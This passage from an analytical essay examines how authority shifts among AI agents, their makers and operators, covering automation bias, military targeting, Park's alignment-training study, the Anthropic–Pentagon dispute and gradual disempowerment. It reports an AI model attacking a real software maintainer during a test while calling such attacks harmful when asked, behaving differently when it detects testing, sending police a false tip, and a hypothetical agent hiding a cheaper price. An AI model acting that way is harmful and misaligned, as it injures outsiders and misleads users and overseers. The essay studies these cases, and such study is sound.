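Even people who keep their skills may not use them when a machine has already given an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, also described in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly when the wrong advice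 came from a human expert, so the problem isn't specific to machines.

People should not necessarily defer less to AI. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and reduced the work of reading the scans by 44%. In a test of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4, a much older model, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it would have done better to give up some of their authority over the diagnosis.

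### Targeting in the Iran war

War brings the most extreme overload and urgency, two of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole expected to give subordinates more say. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-supported targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven supports human decisions, so it isn't necessarily an agent in the sense used here, but the people who approve its targets face the same problem.

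A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but fifty people sharing the work could spend more than an hour on each. So we can't tell from the pace alone whether officers were rubber-stamping. It would help to know how many people reviewed the targets, what evidence they saw and how often they refused one.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Each explanation implies something different about who was in control. Outdated intelligence could have misled human planners just as easily. If officers ignored warnings, somebody had noticed the problem and the people in charge went ahead anyway. Only over-reliance on AI would mean real authority had shifted toward the system. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

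Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to a September report in Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. By his account, a human had formal authority, but it is still unknown whether that person had the time and information to reject the target.

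## Whether authority passes to the AI agent, its maker or its operator

An officer who approves a target without the time or information to reject it has lost control of the decision, but it is harder to say who has gained it. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to order supplies, and nobody checks most of the orders. Perhaps the agent now decides, because its usual choice goes through unchecked. Perhaps the model's maker does, because the way it trained the model explains why the agent prefers one supplier to another. Or perhaps control has passed to a few people in the hospital group's IT department, who wrote the agent's instructions and set its spending limits. They work for the operator, the organisation that uses the agent.

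Each answer may be right about a different decision, so it helps to ask who could overrule whom.

### The case for the agent

Suppose the agent places 10,000 orders a year and the purchasing manager checks a random 500. If she would have chosen differently in 8% of cases, that includes about 760 of the orders she doesn't check. She could reverse any of them, but she doesn't know which they are. The agent's choice therefore stands in those cases, even though it has no right to decide and hasn't resisted anyone.

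One objection is that an agent with no aims of its own can't hold authority. This seems right if the 760 orders have nothing in common, because the manager has lost some control and nobody has gained it. But if almost all of them favour large suppliers over small ones, that preference has in effect become hospital policy. Lipsky's welfare offices acquired policies in much the same way. An agent can create such a policy just by being consistent, even if it has no aims.

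An agent without aims has a weaker hold on its authority than an ambitious official such as Pinchot, who could rally allies against his opponents. Once the purchasing manager notices the agent's preference, she may be able to end it by adding a sentence to its instructions. An agent would be a more serious rival if it kept acting against people's wishes after receiving information that should have stopped it.

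### An agent that attacked outsiders during a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI found that no harm resulted.

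AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published in October. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make an attack less likely. Yet when researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. An operator who had only questioned the model beforehand would have misjudged how it would behave.

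This doesn't prove that the model had aims of its own, since it could have been pursuing an assigned task with too little regard for anyone else. Either way, the testers hadn't chosen the attack, so they had lost control of it for as long as they didn't notice.

The findings are weak evidence of how often agents do such things in ordinary use. AISI was testing hacking, and it had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. A hospital's purchasing agent would normally have its safeguards on and no reason to attack anyone. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear when there is no sign of a test.

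The findings do bear on ordinary use in one respect, because operators often try to limit agents by telling them facts or rules, and here a highly relevant fact made no difference. Agents have also affected outsiders in other settings. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* describes incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, mostly involving government websites. In one, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. A list of incidents can't show how common they are, though.

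### How training limits what a model will recommend

The maker's claim to authority rests on alignment training, which steers a model toward goals such as safety, honesty and avoiding harm. A customer can write prompts, supply documents and design the workflow, but can't change a commercial model's alignment training. In *Behavioural feasible set* (March 2026), Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements asks how far a customer can move a model's recommendations within those limits.

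Suppose a model has to choose between A and B, and recommends B with probability *p*₀ when the question is neutral. A different prompt changes this probability to *p*. Park measures the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

*d*(*p*, *p*₀) = *p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))

He assumes that in any given situation the maker's training allows a change of at most *κ*. The behavioural feasible set contains every *p* for which *d*(*p*, *p*₀) ≤ *κ*. To reverse the recommendation, the customer has to push *p* below one half, which is possible only if *κ* is at least:

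*d*(½, *p*₀) = −½ ln(4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. The last column of the table converts nats into a ratio. If the model has moved to an even split, each recommendation it makes is, on geometric average, this many times more likely under the new behaviour than under the old.

| Probability of B under a neutral prompt | Change needed for a reversal | Likelihood ratio |
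|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.51 nats | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 nats | 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 2.76 nats | 15.8 |

A customer would hardly notice whether a model recommends B 90% or 99% of the time, but reaching 99% requires a change about three times as large.

The formula gives the *κ* that a reversal would require, but nobody outside the maker can observe a model's actual *κ*. Park therefore tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the levels or stop until it finds the source. Park asked each question neutrally, then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and collected 50 answers for each version. A reversal means that a model favoured the cautious option when asked neutrally but mostly recommended the other one under pressure.

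| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two versions of Llama, a model from Meta, are the best evidence because they differ only in their later training. The commercial models show that the choice of maker matters too. When a decision affected third parties, GPT reversed its advice in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. Neither reversed its advice on physical safety or honesty.

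Park also had the two Llama versions rank five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs. Before alignment training, the model ranked shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, those figures were 28% and 42%. The rankings were about as unequal as before, so the training changed which groups the model favoured without making it neutral.

These results support only limited conclusions. Before alignment training, Llama showed little preference between the options. Even in the ten dilemmas where it leaned toward caution, it chose the cautious option only 58% of the time on average, so a small shift could bring that below 50%. Alignment training also taught the model to follow instructions, so its effect may not come only from the maker's values. All the models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

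A more basic problem is that the prompts described the company's circumstances but did not state what the company had decided. If a manager wrote that company policy is to keep producing below the legal limit and asked for a plan to do so, the model might well comply. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple to see the models' default behaviour, so the results show only that these particular prompts failed.

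The factory manager can read the advice to stop production and carry on anyway, so a recommendation isn't a decision either. The maker gains real authority only if managers routinely defer to the model, or if an agent carries out the choice. Even then, people who eat the food would probably be glad that the model was hard to talk out of its caution.

### Shadow principals

A maker could also use its influence for its own benefit. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a printer for under £300. The agent finds the same printer at two shops, for £240 and £260, but shows her only the £260 offer because its maker has a deal with that shop. She approves the purchase, but would have objected if she had seen the lower price.

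Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, uses the term "shadow principals" for developers whose influence over an agent is "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete" while the agent supposedly acts for the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already applied the term to platforms and advertisers as well. A human broker has a legal duty of loyalty to the client. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, point out that such duties let people trust human agents they can't closely supervise. Lee wants to adapt this body of law to AI agents because it currently has no good way to deal with the developer's role.

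These legal and economic arguments don't measure how often developers steer agents against their users, but they describe a kind of influence that Park's tests would miss. A customer can discover that a model is stubborn by asking it the same question in different ways, but the printer buyer couldn't detect the steering without knowing about the other shop.

### The staff who set the agent's limits

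An agent with no ambitions of its own serves whoever configures it, like the bureaucratic apparatus Weber described. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, similarly argues that power struggles persist in an organisation that uses AI agents, but that the agents shift the main source of leverage to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. An organisation's agent layer consists of its configured agents and their software and settings.

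Suppose a company's policy requires department heads to approve every invoice above $500, or 3,000 of its 10,000 invoices a year. The payments agent has a backlog, so an administrator raises the limit in its settings to $5,000. Department heads now see only 200 invoices a year. They have lost 2,800 decisions that the written policy still assigns to them, although the administrator only wanted to shorten the queue.

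If the administrator had told twenty human clerks to ignore the $500 rule, one of them would probably have asked who had approved the change. Shariff similarly argues that organisations have always had gaps between their written rules and their practice. Employees used to make up for those gaps with their own judgement, but an obedient agent doesn't.

The administrator's authority is fragile, because any senior manager who finds out can change the setting back and discipline the administrator, although a number in a settings file is easy to miss. The way the maker trained the model also limits this authority, since no setting will make a model do what it reliably refuses to do.

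There is less evidence for this answer than for the maker's influence. Shariff proposes to measure the gap between written and actual authority by comparing decision logs with the rules, mapping who influences whom and interviewing staff. He also proposes a separate audit of who controls the agents' design. He hasn't yet tried these methods in an organisation.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows more clearly what a maker and an operator can each do, because two courts examined it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

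Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave it three days to agree and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

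Anthropic had little control over the models the Pentagon was already using. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. SpaceX, by contrast, can cut off Starlink during a battle.

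Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had wanted more than this. According to him, its leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Such calls would have given Anthropic a say in individual operations. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

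Training gave Anthropic more influence than the contract did, but a government customer could get Anthropic to accommodate it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The agency complained, and Anthropic worked with it to make the model usable for its purposes. A small business might have had to accept the refusals.

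On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside one of the two designations. A week later, Michael said the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on a separate 2018 law.

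Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". It held that Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

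The majority's point about new versions is probably the best argument for the maker's authority. A customer that wants the latest model has to accept whatever its training has changed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, which gives the Pentagon some protection, but tests only reveal the changes that someone thought to look for.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would.

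Anthropic could refuse a contract term, and the Pentagon could not make it sign. But Anthropic could not stop an operation, and the Pentagon could stop using Claude and keep its contractors from using it in Pentagon systems. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer argued at the appeals hearing that the government could simply have declined to buy the model. Both sides openly claimed the right to decide, so the quarrel wasn't drift. Authority would have drifted if the Pentagon had gradually, and without noticing, come to plan its operations around what Claude would do.

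### Two models withdrawn by order

The government can overrule a maker and all its customers at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Organisations that had built their work around those models had to use something else until they returned on 1 July.

The order determined whether anyone could use the models, not what the models would recommend or which permissions a customer gave them. It was also an open use of legal power. The wider system for approving new models looks more like drift. An executive order the same month had called for a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the result was licensing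 in practice.

### How easily a customer can change models

A maker has less power over customers who can easily switch models, and other models are not far behind the best. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. A maker can't switch off a copy that a customer runs on its own computers, and the customer can retrain it, which removes the limit that Park describes.

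Switching to another company's model still takes work. An organisation may have written its prompts around one model's quirks and connected its tools and records to one company's software. Its staff have learned which mistakes to look for, and a new model will make different ones.

Suppose an insurer uses agents for 60 tasks. Adapting and testing each one for a rival maker's model costs £6,000, or £360,000 in total, and mistakes in the first few months cost another £140,000, so switching costs £500,000. Staying also costs money, because a maker can't patch a model like ordinary software and has to replace it with a newly trained one, which the insurer has to test. If testing the current maker's next version would cost £200,000, switching costs only £300,000 more than staying. Over two years, the insurer would accept at most £150,000 a year in higher prices and unwanted choices before switching.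 Frequent new versions therefore weaken lock-in, provided the customer tests them.

The Pentagon's experience is consistent with moderate switching costs. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, but the phase-out period was six months. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude during that time, while banning other contractors from using it. Maven was reportedly still running Claude the day after the president's order, when the Iran war began.

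Switching makers doesn't help much if they all train their models alike. In Park's tests, a company that wanted different advice on physical safety would not have got it by switching from Claude to GPT. Park also suggests that organisations may hand models the decisions that divide their managers, because the model's fixed preferences settle the argument. Managers would then get less practice at settling such disputes and would find it harder to do without the model.

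If models become easy to exchange, the operator's own staff may gain the most authority. The instructions, permissions and records usually stay with the people who maintain them when the model changes. The company with the payments agent could replace its model in a month, and the new one would still pay invoices of up to $5,000 without asking the department heads.

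## Whether many small shifts could add up to a lasting loss of human control

The department heads who no longer see invoices under $5,000 could get that authority back if one senior manager checked the agent's settings. In most of the earlier cases, someone outside the arrangement, such as an auditor, a legislature or a rival supplier, could also step in. Some researchers worry that AI will weaken all of these outsiders at once. Their argument has five premises:

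1. Real authority moves to AI systems in many institutions.
2. People can't take it back, because they have lost the competence to do the work and have no alternative to the AI.
3. Losses in one institution make losses in others more likely.
4. The resulting choices depart from people's interests.
5. No remaining institution can correct them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step toward a lasting loss of control doesn't automatically support the other steps. Delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower people, because they may keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss is permanent only if humanity also has no realistic way to restore its influence.

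The conclusion is therefore less certain than any single premise. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a 33% chance. At 95% each, the chance is 77%.

### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published version of the argument. Its central claim is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work. People also steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the paper suggests that the need for their work may matter more, and that this is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need it. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems seek power or that their abilities suddenly leap ahead.

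In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and businesses would have less reason to produce for people.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and soldiers or officials can refuse an order. The discretion that lets welfare office staff depart from the law also lets them soften a cruel law. Culture depends on people too, so a belief that badly harms those who hold it tends to die out with their community, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

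Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get food, energy or land because AI-run businesses can pay more. Both outcomes could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

The best available evidence for the claim about states comes from countries whose governments get their money from oil. These governments depend less on taxpayers and may therefore listen to them less, but the evidence is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states still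 need human soldiers and officials, however, so they test only part of the claim.

Critics have also questioned the assumption that humans are in control now. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, February 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but asked when humans were ever in control. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 American policy questions and, after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests, found that average citizens had little independent influence.

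Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions satisfy people's wishes to some degree. If ordinary voters have little influence, their usefulness as workers and taxpayers may protect them more than their votes do, and losing that usefulness would be more dangerous for them.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, restated the argument for general readers in the Guardian in May 2025. He stressed that people may give up their roles willingly, because the AI systems that replace them will be pleasant and useful.

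### Competition between AI systems

Cowen's main objection is that he sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against humans. He compares this to human societies, where a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit people who aren't criminals. He also expects ownership of AI to stay widely spread, because people were already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for very little money. He thinks "checks and balances forever" is the more likely result.

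The argument doesn't require collusion, though. Kulveit and colleagues describe competition as one of the main reasons people hand over decisions. Suppose two insurers sell the same policy for £400, but only one pays staff to review every decision its AI agents make, at £40 per policy. If customers can't see the difference in quality, the other insurer can cut its price to £360, and the first must drop the reviews or lose business. Having ten rival AI models to choose from wouldn't help, because each would be cheaper to use without the reviews.

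Competition does protect people who notice a problem and can go elsewhere. An insurer whose agents reject valid claims will lose customers once people find out. Cowen's objection therefore works well against the idea that one AI system or one company will end up running everything, but less well against practices that suit all competitors, such as spending less on human review.

His example of the lone individual also leaves out that the laws protecting one person protect millions of others, and that society needs most of those people to work. If society no longer needed any of them to work, the example would be weaker evidence of how safe they were.

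### Taking the work back

The second premise is false for some institutions. The Coast Guard, for instance, took the Deepwater program back from its contractor. But it had a visible failure to react to, and it could get help from the Navy. If the Navy had given up its own expertise in the same decade, the Coast Guard would have found it harder to take the program back.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen in many places at once. People stop training for a job when they expect AI to take it over, and employers stop paying for the training, even before the AI can do the work well enough. Suppose medical students avoid radiology for ten years because they expect machines to read the scans. A health service that then wanted radiologists again couldn't hire them from another hospital, because every hospital would be short of them. It would have to wait years for new ones to qualify.

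Organisations can also replace one AI system with another, which is often much easier than going back to human staff. Switching is useful when one supplier's model is worse than the others, but it doesn't return the decision to people if they can't judge the new system any better than the old one.

### Resistance and recovery

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening, disagree about it and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The people whose jobs AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

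The effects would also differ between countries. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections could soften the shock of lost jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party could slow the spread of AI if it chose to. A loss of control in one country would therefore not necessarily lead to a loss everywhere.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and the argument is about what happens when employers no longer do. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a state predict and suppress protests. Conflict might also leave a government or a faction in control instead of the public.

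Attempts to fix one institution may weaken another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would keep their spending power but depend on the government for it, while the government would depend less on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax.

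A toy model shows why it matters whether recovery keeps pace. Let *x* be the share of important decisions in which people could enforce their own choice, and let *a* be the share they lose to new delegation each year. Suppose they win back control at a rate of 0.2*x*(1 − *x*). This is small when *x* is near 1, because they have little to win back, and small when *x* is near 0, because they have little influence left to use. Control then changes at the rate:

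d*x*/d*t* = 0.2*x*(1 − *x*) − *a*

If people lose 3 percentage points a year (*a* = 0.03), *x* settles at about 82%. Recovery can't exceed 5 points a year, so if the loss rises to 6 points, *x* falls until it reaches zero. If the loss then drops back to 3 points, *x* returns to 82% only if it is still above 18%; below that, it keeps falling.

With these numbers, *x* takes about 43 years to fall from 82% to 18%. People would have decades to act, but there would be no obvious sign when returning to the old rate of delegation stopped being enough.

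The numbers are invented, but the model helps show where the two sides disagree. Jedlička expects people to resist harder as they lose more control, which would raise the 0.2. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make organised resistance harder, which would lower it. At 0.1, recovery could never exceed 2.5 points a year, so even the original loss of 3 points would eventually leave people with no control.

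### Using AI to check AI

AI systems can also help people supervise other AIs. Anthropic's automated check, for example, caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. A principal with good checkers might keep more control over AI agents than she had over human staff. She would have to trust the checker, but she could test it by planting mistakes and counting how many it finds.

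This is a strong reply to the fourth premise if the danger is that agents depart from their instructions, but Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about what happens when every agent follows them.

Suppose a landowner can earn £2 million a year by building flats or £3 million by building a data centre. Her agent recommends the data centre, the developer's agent negotiates a fair price, and the council's agent confirms that the plan meets the rules. A checker would find nothing wrong with any step. When people earn good wages, a shortage of flats pushes up rents until somebody builds more. But if most people have lost their wages, rents can't rise, so the next site becomes a data centre too.

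In this example, the would-be tenants can lose out even if everyone keeps control of their AI agents, and whether or not those agents have aims of their own. The landowner gets what she wants, but the tenants were never her agent's principals. Their remedy is political, since a council that still answers to its voters can reserve land for housing. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the fifth.

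### Slow institutions

Institutions may change too slowly for any of this to happen soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They consider institutions an important source of stability.

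In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect adoption to lag decades behind invention in some fields.

Slowness gives people time to see problems and respond, and it weakens forecasts that put the loss of control only a few years away. But the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on speed. Slow institutions are also slow to correct mistakes, as the Pentagon has been with F-35 upkeep. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect existing institutions to cope as they are. They want serious reforms, and they call society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected defence against AI risks.

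Governments can still act fast when they want to, as the US government did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. This is evidence against the fifth premise for now, since a state can overrule an AI company. But it doesn't show that citizens would keep control of a state that no longer needed their taxes or their work.

### Two royal families that lost control

In a few historical cases, principals lost real authority for generations. The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now mainly France, Belgium and western Germany, from the fifth century. Their mayors of the palace began as managers of the royal household but over time took charge of armies and of access to the king. Several kings came to the throne as children, which made it easier for others to govern.

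In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald put his own candidate, probably his son, on the throne of the eastern kingdom. The attempt failed, and his enemies had him killed. His family recovered, and from 687 his nephew Pippin was the most powerful man in the Frankish lands. Yet the king's court could still rule against the family, as it did in 710 in a dispute over market tolls with Pippin's son, also a mayor.

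That changed under the next mayor, Charles Martel. When the king died in 737, Charles governed for four years without appointing another. His sons, who faced revolts, found a new king in 743, which suggests that the title still had some use. In 751 one of them, Pippin the Short, took the crown. According to the Frankish royal annals, Pippin had asked the pope whether it was right for kings to have no power, and the pope replied that whoever had the power should be called king. Pippin had the last Merovingian's long hair cut off and sent him to a monastery.

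The best-known description of the powerless kings comes from Einhard, a courtier of the family that replaced them. He wrote that the king sat on his throne and gave ambassadors the answers he had been taught. Einhard had a motive to make the old dynasty look useless, and the ruling of 710 suggests that the kings lost control later than he implies. Still, the crown protected them for about a century after Grimoald's failure, until the executor took the crown as well.

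In Japan the emperors kept their formal authority for much longer. From 1192 military rulers called shoguns, appointed by the emperor, held most of the real power, although at times it passed to their regents or to regional lords. Two emperors tried to take power back. Go-Toba went to war in 1221, lost and was exiled. Go-Daigo succeeded in 1333 with the help of a general who had changed sides, but three years later the general drove him from the capital and then became shogun. The Tokugawa family, who held the title from 1603, issued rules in 1615 under which the emperor was to concentrate on scholarship.

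The emperor's formal authority became useful again after American warships arrived in 1853. In 1858 the shogun's government asked Emperor Kōmei to approve a trade treaty. He refused, and the government signed anyway, which let its opponents claim to be defending the emperor. In January 1868 the leaders of Satsuma and Chōshū, two regional domains with their own armies, proclaimed the return of imperial rule and then defeated the shogun's forces. The new emperor, Meiji, was fifteen. Men from those two domains made most of the important decisions for decades.

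The Japanese emperor's formal right to rule outlasted nearly seven centuries of military government and helped end it, but it gave him little real authority. The right mattered because a rival group had an army and needed a lawful reason to use it. The last Merovingian had no such ally, since the pope wanted Frankish help against his own enemies in Italy.

This is only partly reassuring for people who have handed their decisions to AI. Laws that reserve decisions to humans could stay on the books for a long time and become useful again, but only if someone with real power wants to enforce them. Mayors and shoguns also still needed farmers and soldiers, a protection that AI might remove. Two well-known cases can't show how often lost authority comes back, and in both, power moved within a small elite.

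### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control. Among the experts, 127 said they had expertise in this risk.

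The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by September 2030. They gave every risk at least a 5% chance, even if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. Only five risks were above 10%, and loss of human agency was not one of them, so the experts put it at between 5% and 10%. They were more worried about AI concentrating power in the hands of a few people or companies, which they put at 11% with precautions and 18% without.

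These figures are weak evidence about a permanent loss of control. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy, and people could recover from most such disasters. Five years is also short for a process that is supposed to be gradual. One expert thought the worst would come later but that most of the chances to prevent it might fall within those five years.

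The experts' comments suggest they had different harms in mind. One was thinking of suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support. Another gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, or 5% with precautions, and mentioned gradual disempowerment by name. An average of their answers combines estimates of different events.

The survey does not independently confirm the argument either. Saeri and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* when they explain why the concentration of power may be hard to prevent, and at least some of the experts already knew the idea. Of the 826 experts whose responses the researchers could track, 163 took part, and people who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

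The survey shows that many people who work on AI risk take the possibility seriously, but measuring the steps in the argument directly would be more useful. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Those figures would help test the first premise. Testing the second would require finding out how long a hospital, a bank or a tax office could keep working with its AI agents switched off.

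## Oversight arrangements that have kept or recovered control

A hospital that could run for a week with its AI agents switched off would still have real authority over them, because it could refuse their proposals and keep operating. Few organisations keep that much spare capacity. Most rely on less demanding arrangements, such as the complaint channels and procedural rules that legislatures use to oversee agencies. Companies, armies and space agencies have tried several others, and the strength of the evidence that they work varies widely.

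### Separating proposals from approval

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps. Someone proposes it, someone approves it, someone carries it out, and someone checks the results and sets the rewards. Organisations usually have the same people propose and carry out decisions, because those people know the work. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that when those people don't bear most of the financial consequences, organisations survive by having others approve the decisions and check the results.

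Accountants have different clerks bill customers and record their payments. A clerk who does both can bill a customer £1,000, pocket £200 of the payment and record £800. If a colleague records the payments, the two of them have to conspire to steal the money.

Having one person approve decisions and another carry them out takes time and adds salaries, and it isn't always worthwhile. In a small firm where one person knows everything that matters, a second person's approval adds little. Fama and Jensen argue that such firms protect themselves by making the decision-maker the owner. For example, a baker who owns her bakery loses her own money if she buys a bad oven.

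The arrangement limits the executor's freedom to pursue its own aims but does less to offset the executor's superior knowledge. Fama and Jensen accept that a company's own managers are usually the most influential board members, because they know the most, and that they often nominate the outside directors. To keep managers in check, Fama and Jensen rely on the outside directors' concern for their reputations and, as a last resort, on takeovers. In Harris County the roles were formally separate, with prosecutors proposing findings and judges approving them, but the judges mostly signed what they received.

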